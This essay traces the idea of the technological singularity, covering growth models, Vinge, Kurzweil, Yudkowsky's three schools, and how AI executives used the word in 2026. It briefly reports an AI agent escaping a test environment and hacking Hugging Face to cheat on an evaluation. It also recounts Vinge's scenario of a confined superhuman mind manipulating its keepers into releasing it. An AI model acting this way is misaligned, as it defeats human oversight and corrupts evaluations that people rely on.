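# The technological singularity and technological maturity as ideas in long-range forecasting

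## What the word "singularity" means

The technological singularity is a supposed future point, usually the creation of intelligence greater than any human's, after which change would become too fast or too strange for present models of the world. Futurists borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics and never settled on one meaning. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Some imply one another, others describe things that people only expect to happen together, and many writers use several without saying when they switch. Sandberg reports that some critics would rather drop the word altogether.

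### The mathematical idea

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is a fixed date, has one at T. Ten years before T, the function equals 0.1. It reaches 1 with a year to go, 10 with a tenth of a year to go, and 1,000 with about nine hours to go. It passes any given number, however large, before T. At T it is one divided by zero, which has no value.

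Whether a growing quantity ever does this depends on how it grows. For example, three bank accounts could each start with $100 and initially earn interest at a rate of $1 a year, added continuously.

- The linear account earns the same $1 every year for ever.
- The exponential account earns 1% of whatever it holds.
- The hyperbolic account has an interest rate that rises with the balance: 1% on $100, 2% on $200, 10% on $1,000.

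| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 50 | $150 | $165 | $200 |
| 75 | $175 | $212 | $400 |
| 90 | $190 | $246 | $1,000 |
| 99 | $199 | $269 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $200 | $272 | no value |

The exponential account doubles about every 70 years. The hyperbolic account doubles after 50 years, then after another 25, then after another 12½, and so on. The sum of these waiting times approaches 100 years but never reaches it, so an endless series of doublings fits inside one century. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes a model of this shape that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff built in 1985. In the model, AI systems do the research that keeps computer speeds doubling. Each doubling makes these researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third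 half a year, and computer speed reaches infinity by the end of year four.

Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the nine meanings of "singularity" and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. Ord treats the model's infinite value at time T as a sign that a factor missing from the equations must take over before then. A hyperbola can still describe the years before that factor takes over well, just as an exponential can describe a population that will one day run out of food.

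The name has nevertheless led people to argue against a literal infinity. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity needs doubling times that shrink to zero, and that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the second claim in a comment under the post. Christiano pointed out that human population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1%, then to 1%, as in the hyperbolic account. Christiano did not think the rate could rise for ever, so the two do not really disagree about the infinity itself.

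### Why an exponential curve has no special date

In year 70, the exponential account holds about $200 and is growing at 1% a year. Measured in units of $200 instead of $100, its next 70 years look exactly like its first 70, so the curve's shape doesn't single out any year.

The point at which an exponential curve appears to bend upward depends on the scale of the chart. On linear axes, the curve looks flat for a long time and then steep. If the chart is extended by another century, the part that looked steep now looks flat, and a new bend appears further right. Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, made this the central point of *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). He wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it too would have put the singularity at about that time.

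Kelly was criticizing the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a singularity. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that an exponential mathematically "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he argued that later doublings matter more. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million in three more doublings, with far larger consequences.

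That is a fair answer, but if the curve supplies no date, the forecaster has to get one by choosing a threshold, such as the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the date is only as good as that threshold. Kelly's argument does not apply to hyperbolic growth. In the table, the hyperbolic account breaks down in year 100 whether someone does the calculation in year 0 or in year 90.

### The black hole

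The other source of the metaphor is the black hole, which has a singularity at its centre, where the equations of gravity give infinite density. The centre is surrounded by the event horizon, a surface that nothing inside it can escape, not even light. Futurists who speak of a singularity usually have the horizon in mind. Kurzweil makes this comparison explicitly, saying that nothing is infinite at the horizon but that an outsider can hardly see past it.

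The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who gave the technological singularity its name, drew on both mathematics and physics. The notes for Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, describe a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Vinge took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Vinge's 1993 essay had already described the technological singularity as a point at which people must discard their old models.

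The analogy is loose because physics fixes the location of a black hole's horizon for every observer outside it, while a horizon in history depends on how much the people looking ahead understand. Better understanding could push that horizon back.

Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had two mathematical singularities, one at the centre and one at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon was a by-product of the coordinates, while the one at the centre remains under any change of coordinates. Ord applies this distinction to AI. If engineers track the average time between failures as a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes at some task, that measure goes to infinity on the day the system becomes perfectly reliable. If they track the share of correct answers instead, the same progress ends at 100%, without a singularity.

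### Onset, process and end state

Much of the confusion about the singularity arises because people use the word for an onset, a process and an end state, which could be far apart in time.

The word "singularity" can refer to an onset, a process or an end state. The onset is the arrival of the first intelligence greater than human, which is how the Singularity Institute, a research organisation devoted to the subject, defined the singularity. The process is runaway improvement, in which machines able to design better machines produce ever more capable successors. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers treats this as the core sense of the word, between a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable results) and a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity). The end state is a civilisation that has attained nearly all the technology that physical law allows.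 The proper name for this state is technological maturity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Three terms for kinds of AI help distinguish these. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This last definition concerns only effects, so a system could meet it without surpassing human intelligence.

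Chalmers makes a similar distinction using three labels: AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The first AI+ is the onset, and the progression from AI+ to AI++ is the process. Even AI++ is some way from maturity, because any mind, however intelligent, still has to discover things and build them. Ord points out that even the best possible reasoner would need to run experiments to gain knowledge.

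Any one of the three can happen without the others. Sandberg describes an onset with no runaway, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. People are poor at telling apart degrees of ability below their own, so for years they notice little. When the machines then cross the narrow human range and keep going, it would feel like an explosion to the people watching, even though the pace hasn't changed.

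A runaway process could also stop well short of maturity. Ord lists limits it might reach first: the best possible silicon chip may fall far below what physics permits, neural networks may fall far below the best possible algorithms, and the training data may lack whole areas of knowledge.

A civilisation could also reach technological maturity slowly. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom plots two paths to a "posthuman condition", meaning a level of technology or wealth at which human life has changed radically. One path rises steeply and the other gradually, and only the steep one is a singularity. The posthuman condition is a lower bar than technological maturity, but slow progress could reach either given enough time. Bostrom adds that believers in a singularity usually expect it to be sudden and to come within a few decades, and that these are separate claims.

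Many popular accounts merge the onset of the singularity with the end state. Kelly describes a version circulating in 2006 in which superhuman AI arrives in about 2040 and works out how to repair bodies or move minds into computers, so anyone who stays alive until then will live forever. Kelly objected that greater intelligence may not be enough to defeat death quickly, and that minds may not be very portable. The objection applies well beyond immortality. Even with a date for the first superhuman machine, anyone who wants to date everything such a machine might eventually make possible has to argue for the interval between the two.

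### Yudkowsky's three schools

The best-known attempt to classify the arguments about the singularity is a September 2007 post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. Yudkowsky divided singularity thinking into three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

The accelerating change school, whose leading advocate is Kurzweil, argues that people underestimate future change. They intuitively expect roughly as much change as they have already lived through, but technological progress builds on itself and accelerates. The strong form of this view holds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

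Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past and be much weirder than most science fiction. The strong version of the claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. The argument is that a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, and would likewise have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do.

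Yudkowsky named the statistician I. J. Good and himself as representatives of the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds are better at making minds smarter. In the strong version of the claim, this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away at the speed of transistors rather than neurons and produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit.

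Yudkowsky complained that people mashed all this into "Singularity paste". The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. The strong event horizon claim rules out any such prediction. The strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the prediction is wrong, because progress would stop following the old curve once faster minds took over the research. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict, though less sharply, because anyone who says that superintelligence will follow quickly, and before physical limits slow progress, is already predicting something beyond the horizon.

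The division works better for classifying claims than for classifying people. For example, Kurzweil, the chief advocate of accelerating change, uses the event horizon to explain the word "singularity", but he weakens the idea by saying that seeing past the horizon is difficult and that intelligent people can still say meaningful things about what lies beyond it.

Yudkowsky also rejected a definition from an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, which described the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He objected that this was only a definition, with no argument attached, so nothing followed from it. Sandberg included it among the nine meanings and modeled it. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, knowledge grows exponentially at first, then slows as the remaining facts get harder to find.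 The singularity would then be the historically brief passage from a world without technology to one with nearly all of it. Of the nine meanings, this one comes closest to making the singularity and technological maturity parts of the same event, but only because it assumes that the supply of discoveries runs out.

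## How the term came into use, 1958 to 2026

### Von Neumann and Vinge

People usually trace the term "singularity" to a sentence Stanislaw Ulam wrote in 1958, in a long tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers, had died the year before. Ulam, a friend and colleague from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recalled a conversation with him about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live. Ulam wrote that this seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them.

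Ulam gave no date for the conversation and was paraphrasing, so von Neumann may never have used the word. In the theory of complex functions, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function neither settles to a value nor goes to infinity. In any region around that point, however small, the function takes almost every possible value. The function 1/(T − t) has a milder kind of singularity, because it goes to infinity as t approaches T. If Ulam meant the technical term, he was describing a history that becomes unintelligible, which has little to do with speed. But "essential" is also an ordinary English word, and one sentence isn't enough to tell which sense he meant.

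The passage owes much of its fame to Vinge (1993), who quoted it in *Technological Singularity* and added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman minds. That reading is plausible, since von Neumann's own essay on the theme, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), dealt with nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate. Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential, and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". So the word had two senses almost from the start. It could mean ordinary technology accelerating until life changes beyond recognition, or the arrival of something smarter than people.

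Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, had first put the idea into print ten years earlier. In a short column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a magazine of popular science and science fiction, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. (Some chronologies misdate the column to January 1993, including History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*.)

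The novel *Marooned in Realtime* followed in 1986. In it, a few people travel into the far future inside bubbles in which time stands still, and come out to find that everyone else vanished in the 23rd century, when technology was advancing very quickly. They argue about whether humanity died or turned into something they can't recognise, and some of them call the event the Singularity. The plot suits the idea well because nobody who could explain what happened is left.

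Most later writers cite a talk that Vinge gave at the VISION-21 Symposium, held on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the symposium. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version of the talk that winter. Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would end the human era and make what followed unknowable, and he expected such intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030.

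Vinge's essay carried a notice allowing anyone to copy it for noncommercial purposes if they copied all of it, which probably helped it spread on the early internet. Vinge also predicted that the idea of the singularity would loom larger over human affairs "until the notion becomes a commonplace", and that prediction has come true, whether or not his others do.

### From a mailing list to a bestseller

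The word had followers before the famous essay appeared. The Extropians, the technological optimists whose definition Yudkowsky later rejected, started a magazine in 1988 and an email list in 1991. That year one of them, writing as Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" for a person who believes in the singularity. The list was small, but several of its members later shaped the debate, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg.

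Yudkowsky soon gave "singularitarian" the more active meaning of someone who works to bring about the singularity and make it go well. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on that basis, originally to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he had concluded that such an AI would probably be dangerous unless its designers first solved the problem of giving it the right goals. The institute turned to that problem and spent most of its years under that name warning people about the singularity.

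Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a mass audience. It forecast human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and machines around 2045. Kurzweil based his singularity on long-term trends of accelerating technology, so his use of the word was closer to Ulam's than to Vinge's. Many readers first met the word in his book and associated it with nanotechnology, immortality and a predicted date.

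The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford in May 2006, and the Singularity Institute held more almost every year until 2012. They brought together futurists, AI researchers, philosophers and investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Around the time of that summit they met Peter Thiel, a backer of the institute, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. When Hassabis spoke of the singularity in 2026, he was using a term from the circles where DeepMind had found its early funding.

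Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University in 2009 at a NASA research park in California. Despite its name, it ran short courses for executives and founders. The courses covered technologies that improve exponentially and had little to do with superhuman intelligence. By this time the word "singularity" was associated with a research group worried about extinction, a bestselling book that promised very long life, and this business school.

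Academic philosophers took up the idea late. In 2010, Chalmers published a long analysis in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, where he observed that most of the discussion so far had taken place outside universities, on internet forums and at the institute's workshops. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. The journal ran a large set of replies in 2012, and Springer published the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* the same year.

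### Why researchers changed their words

The first institution to take the word "singularity" as its name gave it up just as journals began to accept the term. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Singularity Summit and its own name to Singularity University. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a month later.

Bostrom objected to the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to publicize the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that people had used the word in too many senses and that it had picked up an almost religious air of technological utopia. Others had already mocked that air by calling the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", a joke that goes back to the science fiction of the 1990s. Researchers who wanted grants or a government's attention had good reason to choose a term that didn't bring the joke to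 mind.

Several other terms were available. Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had popularised "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s as a name for the field's original ambition, when most AI research had narrower goals. "Superintelligence" was older, and Bostrom's book made it standard. "Transformative AI" came into wide use after 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined it.

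Each of these terms covers part of what "singularity" meant. "AGI" refers to a machine that can do what people do and leaves open what happens next. "Superintelligence" refers to Vinge's greater-than-human mind, whether it took a week or a century to develop. "Transformative AI" is defined only by the size of the upheaval it causes.

All three new terms leave out the claim that foresight fails at some point. The people who adopted them mostly wanted to forecast, which meant surveying experts, attaching probabilities to years and working out what governments should do. "Singularity" is awkward for that purpose because, in Vinge's sense, it marks the point where forecasts stop working.

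A drawback of the new, separate terms is that people can easily argue for years about the date of AGI and hardly mention what would follow. "Singularity" at least reminded people that someone expected a superhuman machine, rapid runaway progress and a very strange world to arrive together.

The replacement terms did not stay precise either. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, lists statements about AGI by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In 2023 Musk said Tesla had worked out "some aspects of AGI". In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when that year ended without it, he moved the date to 2026.

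### The word returns, 2025 and 2026

The older term, "singularity", never fully went out of use. Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024, and Musk had been using the term since at least 2017. In 2025 and 2026, the people running the largest AI companies began using it to describe the present. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025 that described a gradual transformation. At the start of 2026, according to Electrek, Musk announced that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was the year of the Singularity.

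Musk gave his fullest explanation of the singularity in early January 2026, on a podcast hosted by Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University. According to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026), he described it as a point of no return, like an event horizon, at which AI accelerates exponentially past human intelligence and brings an age of abundance. This description combines ideas that Yudkowsky's three schools keep separate. Exponential growth has no point of no return, and if an event horizon hid the future, no one could predict that it would bring abundance.

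Musk's later remarks don't fit a single meaning either. On 31 January he called Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another, "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added, as Fortune (2026) reported, that humanity was using less than a billionth of the Sun's power. By that measure, the singularity would be a long progression towards the physical limits of energy use, which is closer to technological maturity than to the first superhuman machine.

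By the summer Musk was using the present tense again: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity," he wrote, in a post that Sina's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026) dates to 31 July. The evidence for his November remarks is thinner. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum post that passes on an item from the news outlet Ticker, reports that Musk welcomed people to the singularity twice on 22 November. He did so once for the arrival of "unequivocal" superintelligence and once for a new version of Tesla's self-driving software, which he said was 25 times safer. Safer driving software is not a singularity in any of Sandberg's nine senses, and by this point Musk seems to have been using the word for emphasis.

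Hassabis was more careful, though not entirely clear. On 19 May 2026 he closed Google's annual developer conference by telling the audience that "we're at the foothills of the singularity", a line he had debated with colleagues beforehand. When Albergotti asked him about it a few hours later, Hassabis replied that in his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*). Strictly, people in the foothills have not yet reached the mountain, so the two statements are consistent only if the singularity is a long period and the present is its beginning.

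His other remarks support that reading. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), published a week later, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029. He described current progress as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers much more productive but the systems do not yet improve on their own. At Stanford in June, he said he expected people to realise ten years from now that they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

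Hassabis repeated the phrase in a conversation at MIT that aired on 3 December. By then he had handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind and become its chair. Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026) reports that he thought AGI might be only a few years away, but that current systems still made mistakes on basic questions and could not come up with an original conjecture on the level of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a different achievement from proving one. Hassabis thus treated AGI as a milestone on the way to the singularity.

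He also admitted to Axios that he chose the word for effect, saying his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. That doesn't make him insincere, since he gave a date and said what was missing. But the phrase is poor evidence of how close he thinks AGI is, and the date he gave is better evidence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) notes that he prefers "the AI exponential". An exponential curve has no special date, so the phrase suits someone who wants to describe a pace without naming a moment. But it is hardly a more cautious forecast, since the same article reports Anthropic's view that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

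Altman said first that the singularity is here and later that it is about to begin. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026. He was comparing the present with a decade earlier, when he and his colleagues talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it. He did not name a threshold that AI had just crossed.

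Reporters supplied a definition for Altman, but they did not agree on it. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took the word to mean that AI can now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) took it to mean AI that surpasses humans. Quiroz-Gutierrez also pointed out that Altman's usage had moved far from Kurzweil's, in which the singularity is an unmistakable break. Altman's can begin while people are still in control and daily life feels normal. Almost any new capability could count as a sign that a singularity defined this loosely has started.

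The remark sounded more dramatic because, a few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require an AI to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. In this case the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

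In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of these leaders had said what they meant by the term. That was a little unfair, since Musk had offered a definition in January and Hassabis a brief one in May. Marcus then tried several definitions and argued that none had been met. Technology had not accelerated beyond human control, because people could still switch the systems off. People had not merged with machines, which was Kurzweil's version, and they could still see some way into the future. No system far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, the standard I. J. Good set in 1965 for an "ultraintelligent machine". Marcus doubted that later generations would ever call any one moment the singularity, but allowed that Hassabis's "foothills" was a safer claim.

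In his next well-known use of the word, Altman was more cautious about the date and more alarmed about what might follow. In an episode of *The a16z Show*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, released on 6 December 2026, he agreed with the San Francisco crowd that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He seemed to have moved the singularity from the present back into the future, although AI had advanced a good deal in the intervening four months. He may have been using the word for two things, a process already under way in July and a threshold still ahead in December.

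This time Altman said more about what he meant by the word. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him asking what daily life will be like when AI makes discoveries at such a rate. He expected the next generation of models, given enough computing power and some loop of data, to invent things that nobody could have invented before. His examples included video games, new chips, space elevators and nanobots. He said the order in which they would come was probably "very unpredictable", but the trend seemed certain. In the translated conversation in iFeng's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), one of the hosts wondered how people could absorb a thousand years of invention in about a year.

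Altman's position was now much closer to Vinge's than it had been in July. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) reports Altman's view that once models are much smarter than people, it is hard to have a strong intuition about what the models can do or how fast. Altman said he could not confidently predict even 2029. He therefore wanted to limit how far AI may outstrip people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

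He also wanted shared limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to improve AI systems or build their successors. His confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high", and he called this a regretful conclusion for someone who is by nature an accelerationist, a person who wants technology to advance faster. Vinge had thought such limits hopeless, because anyone who held back would only let a competitor get there first. Altman thought the limits need not last forever, because people would get smarter too.

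## Vinge's view that superhuman intelligence ends prediction

Vinge argued in 1993 that existing models could not predict the future once superhuman minds existed. Altman's remark that he could not confidently predict 2029 is a mild version of that argument.

### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge compared the coming change with the rise of human life on Earth and named four ways it might begin. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single mind. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge was more confident that the change would happen because any one of these routes would be enough.

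Vinge noted that the first three routes rely on better computer hardware, and added in a later reprint that the fourth does too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four would be set back.

Vinge based his date partly on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

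Experts disagreed widely about how far computer hardware was from matching the human brain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap would take about 15 years to close and the larger one about 50.

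Vinge also doubted that matching the brain's hardware would be enough to produce self-aware machines. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought they would probably arrive only when computers were well ahead of the brain in raw power, though he didn't say how far ahead.

Vinge based the rest of his argument on speed. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a change by whether creatures live or die. People can imagine a change and work out what would follow, and Vinge reckoned that this solves many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that did it much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. They could also build their own successors, starting the intelligence explosion that Good had described.

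Vinge concluded that developments people had thought might take "a million years", if they ever came, would probably arrive within the next century. He put the phrase in quotation marks and didn't calculate it from anything, but taken literally it implies a ten-thousandfold speed-up, not far from the one he credited to the human brain. Elsewhere in the essay he described a change happening in the blink of an eye, and wondered what the world would be like a day or two later.

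The economist Robin Hanson, in *Singularity* (1998), a message to the Extropians' email list, took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without speeding growth up much. Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers might still do too small a share of the world's thinking to matter, but could do most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that an economy growing as fast as computing power would then double perhaps every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

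Finney's reply deals fairly well with the second problem. The first remains, because growth seems to depend heavily on things other than thinking speed, such as how many people there are and how well they share ideas.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

In Vinge's terms, a weakly superhuman mind thinks like a person but much faster. He introduced the idea to argue that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine and use its results, which the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed doing. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data going in and out, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Three weeks for the masters would give the prisoner more than 57,000 years to find a way out. In the version for the NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the prisoner escapes by offering "helpful advice" that incidentally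 leads to their release.

Strong superhumanity would differ in kind from human intelligence. Vinge found it hard to say exactly what it would be like. To show that it would take more than speed, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the aftermath would come from thinking about the strong kind. Very fast people would still want recognisably human things, and a patient historian could follow what they did. The claim that old models fail therefore depends mostly on strong superhumanity.

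Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy parts of themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He thought human ideas of good and evil would not fit such a world because they assume separate, unchanging minds with only slow links between them. The same problem would arise even in a friendly singularity that let people live forever. A mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

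This forecast of merging minds is fairly detailed for someone who thought the future was opaque. The comparison with a dog gives people a reason to think they would miss something important about a greater mind, but no particular reason to expect minds that merge rather than one enormous mind with fixed boundaries.

### Why Vinge thought it unavoidable

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He thought bans were hopeless because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage that some rival will want. He also doubted that building rules into the machine would help much, because any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a machine without them, and competitors would prefer the more capable one.

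The argument is strongest when each step is profitable and looks harmless, because then nobody has to choose the singularity itself. But it doesn't show that the singularity is inevitable, because Vinge assumed, without arguing for it separately, that rivals could not agree on a limit and check that everyone was keeping to it. He also wrote that people could have some influence by setting the initial conditions, although he compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

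Five years later, Vinge described how badly the competition could end. Two states might each believe that the first to build a superhuman intellect would win permanently. They would spy on each other with improving technology and take very big risks in the final hours. Vinge thought that this contest, unlike most wars, might cause extinction.

Vinge was unusually clear about what would count against his view. The brain might have far more computing power than most researchers believed, or the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right to doubt that machines can think. In either case, Vinge expected hardware progress to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would not be able to automate increasingly complex chip design. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none would become conscious. People would probably see this as a golden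 age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. He proposed, half as a joke, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in chips would make software only linearly more capable.

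For Vinge, signs against the singularity would be large software projects that kept failing and programmers who kept to deterministic methods. He would bet on the singularity if the most powerful systems came to look more like animals than like engineered products. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule, fit that description well. Another sign in favour would be lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving between industries.

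### Can anyone predict what comes after?

All these signs concern whether superhuman intelligence is coming, not whether anyone can predict what happens after it. In 1998 Hanson tried to arrange a proper examination of Vinge's claim that no one can. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September.

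Some of the critics answered a more extreme claim than the one in the 1993 essay. They quoted Vinge as saying that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable", and that people would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand people. Neither line appears in the essay. It does mention an "opaque wall across the future", but to describe what science fiction writers felt when they tried to extrapolate. Still, Vinge told the critics that his intuition favoured the more extreme claim.

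Bostrom pointed out that if, as in the strong version, people can know nothing about the world after the singularity, they have no reason to try to make it go well, because they can't tell what any present action would lead to. Vinge's advice about setting the initial conditions makes sense only if people have some foresight, which the strong version rules out.

The safest predictions about superhuman intelligence rest on physics. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that even a dominant superhuman AI would almost certainly be unable to send signals faster than light, and could not build a device to copy unknown quantum states. Physicists proved the second limit in 1982 from facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People may therefore be able to discover other limits on superhuman minds long before they encounter one. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread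 into space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His prediction depends on an assumption about the superintelligence's goals as well as on physics.

Bostrom expected that if there were many superhuman minds competing independently, economic rationality would predict some of their behaviour. Selection would also make them more predictable, since minds that spread and hold on to resources would come to outnumber those that don't, whatever else they think about. A single dominant mind would have no competitors, so a forecaster would have to consider its goals. Bostrom thought people might be able to guess these, because people will build the first superintelligence and it should keep its creators' values unless they make a serious mistake, though that exception is a large one. He conceded that even someone who knew the goal might not be able to work out which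 arrangement of matter would best achieve it.

Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly and already have sciences of mind to build on, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of a greater mind even if they couldn't match it. Finney argued more modestly that even a butterfly predicts people reasonably well in the few respects its behaviour depends on. It has no idea of human society, but it avoids large animals, which is a good policy towards creatures that sometimes try to catch it.

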